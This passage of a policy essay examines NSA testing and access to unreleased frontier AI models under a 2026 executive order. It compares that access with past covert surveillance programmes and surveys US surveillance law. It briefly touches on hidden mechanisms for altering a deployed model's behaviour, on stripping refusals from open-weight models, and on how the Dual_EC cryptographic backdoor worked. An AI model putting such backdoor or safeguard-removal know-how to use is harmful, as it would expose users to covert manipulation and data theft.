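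Finally, the order bars reading its third section as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The bar limits only what this section authorises and leaves the government's other powers alone. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order. They may well contradict its spirit, but the department relied on a different power.

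The order itself does not limit access to testing. The access goes to "the Federal Government", and the order names no testing unit and states no purpose. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, use and nondisclosure, which the order leaves to a later framework. Nothing in the order itself would stop the NSA from using a covered model for an operation on day 12 of the 30 days. The order also does not require anyone to delete outputs or close accounts on day 31.

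### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the government had completed that framework by the deadline, according to an official who would not describe its contents or say who had seen it. The next day the White House went through it with invited companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

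The known details of the framework come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, only some government employees could access a model. The government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

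These rules are sensible for preventing theft, but they would do less to keep testing separate from operations. Logs can show when an analyst opened the model, but they limit what she does only if someone checks them against a list of permitted uses, and the sources described no such list. The preference for nearly finished models also makes access more valuable to an operator, because the version being tested will behave much like the one the agency might later buy.

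Large developers know more about the rules than small ones. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft. Semafor reported that these companies had not seen the details before the August meeting, so they may have read an earlier version than the one the White House presented. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview, and that by September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the rules to be published.

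It is also unclear whether allies would get access. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and Conner says it is an open question whether the framework bars sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI and any British agency that relies on it could lose early access to American models.

In late August it was still unclear whether the programme was fully operational, according to DiMolfetta.

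### What happens to a flaw that a test uncovers

An example shows why vague terms matter. Suppose that during the 30 days, an NSA tester asks an unreleased model to search for flaws in a file-transfer program that hospitals, banks and foreign ministries use. The model finds a previously unknown flaw that lets a stranger take over the server, and it writes working code to exploit it.

If this is purely a safety test, the tester records that the model can find such flaws, and someone tells the company that makes the program. The company writes a patch, a small update that removes the flaw, for its customers to install. Some hospitals will run the old version for months, and anyone who compares the two versions can work out what the patch repaired.

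The June order told the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and other officials, to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws so that participants don't duplicate work, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which patches are most urgent. The White House launched it that summer as Gold Eagle. The Next Web describes Gold Eagle and the framework as companion programmes, where Gold Eagle finds vulnerabilities and the framework determines which models need review.

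The clearinghouse could get the file-transfer program repaired much faster than a lone tester could. But the order does not require testers to send it every flaw they find, and it does not forbid the NSA to exploit flaws it learns about through the clearinghouse. A company that reports a flaw for repair therefore also informs a signals intelligence agency, possibly weeks before a patch exists. Ropes & Gray also warns that someone could later subpoena the data participants had shared.

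The NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it to break into a foreign ministry's computers. The US government decides whether to disclose or exploit such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other members, which include the CIA and the departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security. Members with an interest have five business days to respond. If they cannot agree, a review board votes, and an agency that objects to the result can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

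The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how much intelligence it could yield. Its members can also choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy, such as limiting how the government uses the flaw or telling users how to protect themselves without revealing it. Under the charter, disclosure is the right choice in most cases, but the charter is executive policy, which a president can change without asking Congress.

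Keeping a software flaw secret has caused harm before. The NSA reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for years, until someone stole its attack code and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used the code in WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

In the file-transfer case, the model's involvement strengthens the argument for disclosure. The board has to estimate whether anyone else will find the flaw. The likely finders include the trusted partners, who will have the model within weeks, and rival developers, who may soon have models just as capable. A flaw that might once have stayed secret for years could be discovered within a month, which also gives an agency that wants to use it a reason to hurry.

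The number of cases is another difficulty. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's first version of Mythos identified thousands of previously unknown flaws. A board that settled ten cases a week would need nearly two years to get through a thousand. Officials could sort the flaws automatically, but whoever designed the sorting rules would then make most of the decisions.

Nondisclosure agreements may also offer a way around the board. Under the charter, agreements with private partners can limit what the government may reveal about a flaw, and the June order calls for nondisclosure terms between the government and developers. If those terms treat everything a model produces during testing as the developer's confidential information, the NSA might need Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission to warn the maker of the file-transfer program. Whether the terms are that broad depends on the framework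 that sets them.

### The NSA and unreleased models

In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) suggested that the government's examination of models went well beyond measuring them. It reported that at least three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

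VandeHei also wrote that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and examines them more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The headline credits the NSA with the whole effort, but in the article the administration asks for the pause and rejects models. He names no officials or rejected models, so these claims are hard to check.

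Firmer evidence shows that the government has influenced releases. OpenAI said on 26 June that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI's statement confirms a delay, but it doesn't show that the NSA caused it.

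The argument for giving the NSA this role is that no one else in government can do it. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption emergency. He is probably right about encryption, because judging whether a new method threatens a cipher takes expert codebreakers, and the NSA employs many of them. But the claim is too strong for testing in general, since CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations. The NSA also doesn't need sole control to contribute its skill, because its experts could advise a civilian body that made the decisions. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between the civilian and intelligence agencies.

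The critics mostly accept that the government should examine dangerous models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls review before release "reasonable in principle" but objects to unpublished criteria and open-ended discretion. The Center for American Progress, where Conner is a vice president, says the export controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. But it warns, using hypothetical examples, that an administration with secret criteria could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. It wants Congress to give presidents a limited power to restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

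Keeping the hacking test tasks secret is easy to defend. Published tests would help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology notes, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But these risks don't justify hiding the deadlines, the permitted uses or the grounds on which officials can delay a release. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government published the encryption key length that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. A comparable measure of hacking ability would be harder to define, but with a public threshold based on computing power, developers could at least know when to expect a review.

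Published rules matter more because the NSA, which wants "all the models" for its own missions, also decides which ones the government should examine before release. A developer hoping for a quick and friendly review therefore has a reason to agree when the NSA asks for a version with fewer refusals or a few more months of access after the test. No public evidence shows that any company has made such a bargain, but outsiders would have almost no way to detect one under the present arrangements. The encryption episode is somewhat reassuring because the NSA warned the public, and did so sooner than the companies had expected. But the agency and a few developers had known of the danger for months before the people relying on the encryption did.

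## How did earlier covert programmes grow?

History is one reason to worry that an agency might use a model it received for testing in its own missions, or use a tool meant for foreign targets on its own citizens. Surveillance researchers use the term "function creep" for the gradual extension of a power or tool to purposes other than the one that justified it. In three of the best-documented cases, telegraph or telephone companies secretly gave intelligence agencies access to their customers' communications. The fourth case involves a suspected weakness in an encryption component that the NSA designed and someone else later exploited.

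### Telegrams and watch lists, 1945 to 1975

During the Second World War, American military censors could read every international telegram and passed relevant foreign ones to military intelligence. In August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to persuade the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages in peacetime. Most of the evidence about what followed comes from *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 report by the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated US intelligence agencies.

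An official at ITT, one of the three companies, refused. The Army's representatives then persuaded a vice president of Western Union to cooperate, returned to ITT and suggested to another executive that his company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed, provided that the Attorney General found the programme legal, and RCA's president also wanted to hear from the Attorney General. The companies' lawyers had advised against taking part. ITT and Western Union were cooperating by 1 September and RCA by 9 October, but the committee found no document showing that the Attorney General had given that assurance by then.

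The executives remained nervous. In December 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June his office asked Congress to change the law. A Senate committee approved an amendment behind closed doors, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department let the bill die because it did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The companies received one more assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked for another. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known of the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK.

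For the programme's first two decades, the NSA received the telegrams on microfilm and paper tape, which limited what it could do with them. Staff sorted them by hand, and several witnesses thought there were too many for anyone to pick out messages by their content. RCA then began storing its telegrams on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could sort them by computer, using lists of words and names. ITT soon changed to magnetic tape too. In 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, so the NSA could copy the tapes nearby. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

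The companies apparently never learned that the NSA was extracting anything except foreign messages, and neither they nor the agency raised the subject. According to the Church Committee's record (1975), the companies had decided at the start to keep no documents. By the 1970s, the few mid-level executives who knew of the arrangement assumed that someone had once checked it.

The NSA's lists included some Americans' names. In the early 1960s the FBI wanted to know who was dealing with Cuba, and the Secret Service wanted warning of threats to the president. In October 1967 an Army general asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing American peace and "Black Power" groups. One senior NSA official remembered the request as unprecedented. By 1973 agencies had put about 1,200 American names on this watch list, about 950 of them from the FBI. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports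 between 1969 and 1973. The messages it intercepted included some about a peace concert and one that mentioned a senator's wife. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters or of foreign control over them.

In July 1969 NSA officials wrote a charter for the work, which they called MINARET. One of its declared aims was to limit who knew that the NSA was collecting this information. The NSA sent out reports without serial numbers or any mention of the agency. General Lew Allen, who became director in 1973, later said the controls were so strict that they significantly reduced the value of the intelligence.

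Another watch list began in 1970, when the federal narcotics bureau suspected that dealers in New York were arranging shipments from a few public telephones. The bureau believed it could not legally tap the telephones, so it asked the NSA to listen to the international line instead. The NSA eventually monitored 19 links between the United States and South America, and the bureau gave it 450 American names to look for. The CIA joined in late 1972 but left within months, after its general counsel objected that this was law enforcement, which the CIA's charter forbade.

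Court cases undermined the secrecy before press reports did. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but left open what it could do about foreign powers. The next year the government dropped a criminal prosecution because the trial threatened to expose the watch lists. A senior Justice Department official had discovered the lists through that case, and the Attorney General told the NSA that their legality was questionable. Allen ended them that autumn, but maintained that the agency had collected the Americans' messages as "an incidental and unintended act".

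The Secretary of Defense stopped SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said the telegrams had lost their value and the risk of exposure had increased. Newspapers revealed parts of the programme that summer, and Church read the committee's findings aloud in November despite the NSA's objections. According to Democracy Now!, the committee's work led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. The act created the FISA Court, which reviews surveillance for foreign intelligence and operates mostly in secret.

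### Stellar Wind and the telephone records

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that court. The agency could intercept calls and emails into and out of the United States when it suspected a link to terrorism. It could also collect records of Americans' calls and internet messages in bulk. These records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The programme, later called Stellar Wind, was meant to find people inside the country who were planning another attack.

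Companies cooperated because the government assured them in letters that the president had authorised the work and, with one exception, that the Attorney General had found it lawful. The exception came during a few weeks in 2004 when the Justice Department would not vouch for the whole programme, so the letter relied on the White House counsel's opinion instead. At least one company, Qwest, reportedly refused to hand over call records without a court order. A few congressional leaders knew of the programme, and the FISA Court's presiding judge knew from early 2002.

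The Justice Department's refusal led the president to narrow the programme, after senior officials threatened to resign. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk in March 2004 but resumed in July, this time under an order from the FISA Court. The New York Times exposed the interception of calls in December 2005. The court extended its orders to telephone records in May 2006 and to the content of messages in January 2007. In 2008 Congress passed a law authorising the interception of foreigners' messages, that remains in force as Section 702, and protected the companies from lawsuits.

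Court approval made the collection more orderly, but it relied on a surprising reading of the law. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that the records of nearly every American telephone call were relevant, because some might lead to a terrorist and the NSA could find those only by searching them all. The court accepted this argument and renewed its order about every 90 days, and the NSA kept the records for five years. The court first explained its reasoning fully in writing in August 2013, after seven years of renewals.

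In one instance, the NSA's programme grew beyond the court's rules, apparently without anyone deciding to enlarge it. The court allowed analysts to search the database only for numbers that they had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that an automated system had been comparing each day's new records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met that standard. The NSA told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. A judge then required case-by-case approval of searches for several months.

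In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists one of the court's orders to a telephone company. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined the programme. *Recommendations to Reform Foreign Intelligence Programs* (Medine, 2014), by the board's chairman, describes the board as an independent agency within the executive branch that balances counterterrorism against privacy. The programme had been collecting records for years and the board had access to classified briefings, but the board reported that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation" (Los Angeles Times, *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records*, 2014).

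The ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* notes that three of the board's five members agreed with the report's conclusions. Defenders of the programme replied that foiled plots are the wrong measure, because the records could also show quickly that a plotter abroad had no contacts in the United States. That is a benefit, but investigators could usually have learned the same thing by requesting the records of particular numbers. The majority, as quoted by Techdirt, said that the programme bore "almost no resemblance" to what Section 215 describes, but accepted that officials had run it in good faith. Officials who want to prevent an attack can therefore go far beyond what a law describes without believing they are evading it.

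Congress banned the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, and the collection stopped that November. The phone companies then kept the records, and the government had to request those connected to specific phone numbers. The NSA shut down this narrower programme in 2019 after concluding that it was not worth the cost and the trouble of following the rules.

### Britain's secret directions

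Britain privatised its national telephone company under the Telecommunications Act 1984. Section 94 of the Act allowed a minister to give telephone companies directions in the interests of national security. The minister could forbid a company to disclose a direction and could withhold it from Parliament. From 2001 ministers used this power to make companies hand over records in bulk to GCHQ, and from 2005 to MI5. The National Law Review describes these records as the "who, when and where" of telephone and internet use, including the location of phones but not the content of messages. Few legislators who voted for the section in 1984 can have imagined that it would cover such data.

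The companies were legally obliged to comply, whether or not they consented. The practice became public without a leak. The campaign group Privacy International sued in June 2015 over the agencies' bulk collections of other personal data, and in September it added a claim about section 94. On 4 November the government admitted the bulk transfers when it published a draft law to replace the old powers. Inforrm (2016) gives the chronology.

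In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British intelligence agencies, settled the main questions in *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016). It held that ministers could lawfully issue such directions under domestic law, according to New Law Journal's *Human rights* (2016). But it found that the arrangements had breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights until November 2015, when the government admitted the practice and introduced better supervision. Matrix Chambers' *Intelligence Agencies acted contrary to ECHR in collection of bulk data* stresses that the public had only recently learned that these powers had long been used.

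In 2018 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal went further and found that foreign secretaries had for years handed part of their decision to GCHQ, by giving directions so general that the agency could choose which data to demand. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the tribunal ruled that the section 94 scheme had been incompatible with European Union law. By then Parliament had replaced section 94 with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which allowed the agencies to continue collecting communications data in bulk, but under a published law with warrants and new overseers.

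The British agencies made heavy use of the data. MI5 made 20,042 applications to search it in 2015, whereas NSA analysts used about 300 numbers as starting points for searching the American database in 2012. The figures aren't fully comparable, because an NSA search could extend from one number to its contacts, to their contacts and then to the contacts of those contacts. Britain also kept its data for one year, while the NSA kept its data for five. Still, the British programme had become part of ordinary investigative work, and a practice that investigators rely on every day is hard to abandon once it becomes public.

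### Dual_EC and the Juniper break-in

Encryption depends on random numbers, since anyone who can predict the numbers a device uses to make its secret keys can read its messages. The NSA designed Dual_EC, a method for generating such numbers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it as a standard in 2006. The NSA is suspected of building in a weakness that only it could exploit.

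Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain how such a weakness would work. The method uses two fixed public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. The device multiplies Q by *s* to produce its output and multiplies P by *s* to produce the next secret. Now suppose that someone chose the points so that P = *d*Q, and kept the number *d*. Multiplying the point behind the output by *d* gives

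*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P,

which yields the next secret, and from it every later number. With ordinary numbers the trick would be obvious. If Q is 5 and P is 15, anyone can see that *d* is 3. On the curve, as far as the public knows, nobody can work out *d* from P and Q, so only the person who chose the points in this way has the shortcut.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility in 2007. A year later Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, included Dual_EC in the software of devices that many organisations, including parts of the US government, used to protect their internal traffic. Juniper chose its own Q and said it passed the output through another generator first, which would have blocked the attack. But a programming error in the same release skipped this protection. The release also lengthened a random value, sent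 openly at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes to reconstruct the secret. Juniper's devices now exposed 30 useful bytes, which left only 65,536 possibilities to try. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed on a real device that someone who knew *d* could decrypt a connection from a recording of it.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. The intruder presumably knew the matching *d* and so could read the traffic, while anyone who had held the shortcut for the old Q no longer could. The output looked as random as before, so testing the devices would not have revealed the change. In September 2013 the New York Times reported on documents from Snowden that strongly implied the NSA had designed the weakness, and NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual_EC. Juniper told its customers they were safe.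 It did not discover the unauthorised code until December 2015, and its first fix restored the old Q. It later promised to remove Dual_EC altogether.

It is unclear whether this was ever a covert access programme. No outsider knows how Juniper generated its first Q, or whether anyone held its *d*. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had insisted on Dual_EC and that a hacking group linked to China had made the change in 2012. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a national government it did not name had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA.

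Overseers learned little more. The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report covering the incident, but later said it could not find the report. Ten members of Congress then sent the agency a letter, described by CyberScoop, asking about its part in the affair. *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (Schneier, 2020) quotes former intelligence officials as saying that, after the Snowden leaks, the NSA adopted new internal rules for seeking special access to companies' products. The agency would not tell Wyden what the rules were.

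### How access widens, and what a general-purpose model changes

The watch lists grew mostly because the NSA was already collecting the traffic it searched, except for the South American telephone lines, so adding a protester's name took almost no extra work. A frontier model reduces this work further. The computers of the 1960s could search only for listed words, whereas a model can search for people who fit a description, such as those who seem to be organising protests near military bases. An analyst whose agency bought the model for translation can make that request immediately, without a new purchase or an engineer's help. The NSA's reported use of Mythos moved from defence towards offence within a few months, which shows how quickly an agency can change what it uses a model for, although nothing public suggests that the NSA broke a rule.

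A search by description also leaves no list of names. In 1973 the Justice Department could establish that the FBI had more than 600 people and organisations on the NSA's watch lists, because the lists existed. The equivalent evidence for a model is the record of what analysts asked it. Unless the agency keeps that record, overseers may not be able to tell that the work has changed. If it does, they will know far more than they could have learned about the 1960s, when agencies sometimes submitted names by telephone.

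Better technology can widen a programme even when its terms stay the same. Nobody renegotiated SHAMROCK when RCA switched to magnetic tape, yet the change turned a supply of foreign telegrams into a searchable collection of American ones. A contract for a developer's newest model could widen in the same way, since the model may improve several times a year. The model may only be able to summarise a file when lawyers approve its use, but two versions later it may be able to search a hundred databases by itself and decide which leads to follow. If the approval covers the contract rather than what the model can do, nobody has to consider the new capabilities.

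In Stellar Wind's later years, the government relied more on secret interpretations of ordinary words. "Relevant" came to include nearly every telephone call. The NSA had earlier treated help for narcotics police as foreign intelligence because the drugs came from abroad, and had called its collection of Americans' messages unintended even though it had searched for them by name. Promises about AI contain words that are similarly open to interpretation. What counts as "testing" an unreleased model depends on the government's unpublished framework. OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans to its contract with the Department of War, but the protection such a ban offers depends on how the agency interprets "deliberate". Lawyers on both sides may agree on a word's meaning at first, but outsiders cannot challenge a later interpretation that they have not seen.

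The telegraph companies' consent was weak because it depended on spoken assurances and on executives who eventually retired. Today's developers negotiate written terms, and Anthropic's public quarrel with its government customer shows that some will refuse. Another programme like SHAMROCK, which ran for thirty years without questions, is therefore less likely. But companies can still be pressured as ITT was. Officials reportedly wanted other companies to accept terms like those they were finalising with Anthropic, and a developer that objects in secret cannot easily find out whether its rivals have objected too. A developer whose model runs in a government cloud it cannot see into is also in much the same position as RCA, which supplied the material without knowing how the agency used it.

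SHAMROCK had no end date, so it would stop only if someone senior learned of it and acted. Requiring regular renewal is only a limited safeguard. The FISA Court renewed the telephone order dozens of times before the public knew about it, relying largely on the government's account of what the programme did and how useful it was. Access to commercial AI models is more likely to lapse, because models become outdated within months and developers withdraw them. But an agency can keep running a copy of the weights on its own network, and an expiry date on one model does little if the agency automatically receives its successor.

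Overseers usually learned of these programmes late, but at least two attorneys general and two secretaries of defense were generally aware that the NSA was monitoring Americans' international communications and did not stop it. Others may have had little chance to find out. The telegraph companies said they were not paid for SHAMROCK, so legislators would not have seen a payment for its main source of material in a budget. A new use of a model that the agency already has would be just as hard to notice. Congress may examine the request for $9 billion in computing capacity closely and still not learn what analysts later do with it.

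Dual_EC illustrates a further danger, that an outsider could take over the covert access. Checkoway and colleagues point out that an intruder who wants to add secret access to a normal product must usually make extensive changes, which someone may notice. In Juniper's software, the intruder had only to replace one of Dual_EC's constants. A version of a model with fewer safeguards, built for one agency, could similarly save a thief some of the work of removing them. But people can already retrain open-weight models to stop refusing requests, so a stolen government version would help a thief most if it were far more capable than any model available to download. A closer parallel would be a developer giving an agency a hidden way to change how a public model behaves. No public evidence shows that any developer has done so, but an intruder who gained control of such a mechanism could affect every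 user of the model.

### How far the cases generalise

Historians can study these programmes because somebody exposed them, so they are a poor sample and cannot show how often covert access grows. Nobody outside government has real figures, but an invented example shows how the sample could mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 secret programmes grow beyond their purpose. Half of those 20 eventually become public, because growth creates victims and witnesses, but only 5% of the other 80 do. The public would then know of 14 programmes, of which 10, or 71%, had grown, although the true share was 20%. The bias can also run the other way, since an agency that has expanded a programme has more reason to hide it.

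Growth is not always improper either. After the assassination of President Kennedy, it made sense for the Secret Service to ask the NSA for more help. British courts found the section 94 directions partly lawful, and Parliament later chose to keep the power. In 2008 Congress likewise chose to keep much of what Stellar Wind had begun. These choices may have been wrong, but elected legislators made them in public. They can't justify the earlier years, when neither the public nor most legislators knew there was anything to decide.

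Lawyers, worried managers and disappointing results have also limited some secret programmes before press scandals did. In 1970 officials discussed letting the FBI take over SHAMROCK to learn more about domestic unrest, but the FBI did not want the responsibility and the NSA did not want to endanger its relations with the companies. Western Union International stopped supplying telegrams in 1972, after its managers discovered the arrangement. The NSA gave up its bulk collection of internet records in 2011 because the records were not useful enough. A programme that drew on SWIFT, the international bank-messaging network, gained outside reviewers who could stop a search.

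The comparison with AI is also less direct because the telegraph and telephone companies supplied other people's communications, whereas an agency with a model still needs lawful access to the data it feeds in. That requirement offers little protection if the agency already holds the data. The Church Committee's figures suggest how much the agencies' limited capacity to read messages once mattered. Out of millions of telegrams, NSA analysts reviewed perhaps 150,000 a month and left the rest unread because there were too many, but a model could read them all.

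The cases give good reason to doubt that good intentions alone will keep secret access to its original purpose. The officials who ran the telephone records programme appear to have meant well, as do the telegraph executives, who said they had acted from patriotism. The cases are a much worse guide to how quickly the use of secret access could expand. It took about nineteen years, and a change from paper to magnetic tape, before the NSA could search Americans' telegrams by name, but an agency that already holds both the messages and a capable model could make a comparable change by rewriting a prompt.

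## What does United States law allow an agency to do with a model?

In general, a US agency may use a model for anything its staff could lawfully do with the same information. Most of the rules control what information an agency may collect, search, keep and share, and few depend on whether an analyst or a model reads it. So if an agency rewrites a prompt to look for protesters instead of spies, it breaks the law only if the new search violates a rule about the data or about the purpose of the search.

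The rules form four layers. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution is the highest and limits every agency. Statutes come next, chiefly the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Executive Order 12333 is the third layer and covers much of the surveillance the statutes leave out. Presidential policies on AI are the lowest layer. A president can replace them at any time but cannot use them to permit what a statute forbids.

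### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to read the private messages of someone in the United States. The amendment protects Americans abroad more weakly and generally does not protect foreigners abroad, so it places no real limit on using Mythos to look for weaknesses in a foreign ministry's network.

Whether an agency needs a warrant to search messages it has already collected is a harder question, and this is the stage where a model is most useful. The case of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident arrested in 2011, tested this. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support a terrorist group, and had already begun his sentence when the government revealed that some of its evidence came from warrantless surveillance. According to Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches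 Unconstitutional*, an appeals court held in 2019 that searching such a collection for an American's messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. In December 2024 a district judge ruled that the searches in Hasbajrami's case had violated the amendment.

The judge still allowed the evidence because officials had acted in good faith, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. If higher courts agreed with her, the consequences for AI would be large, because one request to a model can set off hundreds of searches of stored messages. It is unclear whether each search would need its own warrant.

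### FISA and the lapse of Section 702

FISA requires the government to get an order from the FISA Court before it wiretaps someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The main exception is Section 702, under which US companies help agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and the court does not approve each target. Once a year, the court reviews the procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the messages. The collection also includes messages that Americans send to targets.

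In 2024 Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans, requiring advance approval, written reasons and records. These searches then fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff report that The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) summarises approvingly. The staff also found that almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information in 2025. This is good evidence that analysts rely on the programme, although a briefing item may cite an intercept without depending on it.

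Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The day before, the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection has continued because the FISA Court approved another year of it in March. That approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal, so that companies would not start refusing to comply.

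The parties disagree less about renewing Section 702 than their leaders' quarrels suggest. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, the administration asked the outgoing Congress to act before the new one could demand warrants. Representative Himes, a Democrat, agreed and warned Republicans that a very different Section 702 would emerge in 2027. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that he told Wired he had seen "zero evidence of abuse". More than two dozen groups replied in a letter that agencies had in recent years used Section 702 to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Himes may have meant only the period since the 2024 reforms, but in 2025 the FBI closed the office that monitored such abuses,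 so new evidence would be harder to find.

Senator Warner thought in November that renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. Privacy advocates complained that he and Himes were spurning the voters (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Durbin, the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubted that any renewal could pass by the end of the year. Trump had tied his support to an unrelated elections bill.

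In April the House passed a renewal until 2029, but the Senate refused to take it up. The bill would have required a monthly review of every FBI search for an American, required FBI lawyers to approve those searches, and set criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. These controls work only if someone recognises that a search for an American has taken place, which was the problem in the FISA Court's latest ruling.

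### The secret ruling on search filters

In an opinion of 17 March 2026, the FISA Court approved the current year of collection but criticised how agencies search the collected data. The opinion is secret, so its contents are known only from press reports and senators' statements. The dispute concerns filters, which narrow the results a search has already returned.

Suppose an FBI agent searches for a foreign arms dealer and gets 5,000 messages. She then picks one American from a list of the people he wrote to, and sees only the 40 messages between the two men. She has logged a search for a foreigner, but she has singled out an American's messages, as a search for him would. According to IBTimes UK, The New York Times reported in April that the court considered this a search for the American and ordered the government to rebuild the filters.

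The rules on searches matter because a computer can effortlessly go through all 5,000 messages, which few agents would do without a particular reason. The opposite view has some merit, since the agent could lawfully have read all the messages and picked out the same 40.

The government already knew about the problem. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that the FBI's "participants filter" had run searches that nobody had counted properly. The FBI switched it off the next month and later restored it with changes, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian account of Wired's reporting. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Justice Department now treats each use of the FBI's tool as several separate searches. This may have solved the FBI's problem, but the 2026 opinion reportedly covers filters more broadly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why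 Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* says that CIA and NSA staff also used such filters to reach Americans' messages without logging a search.

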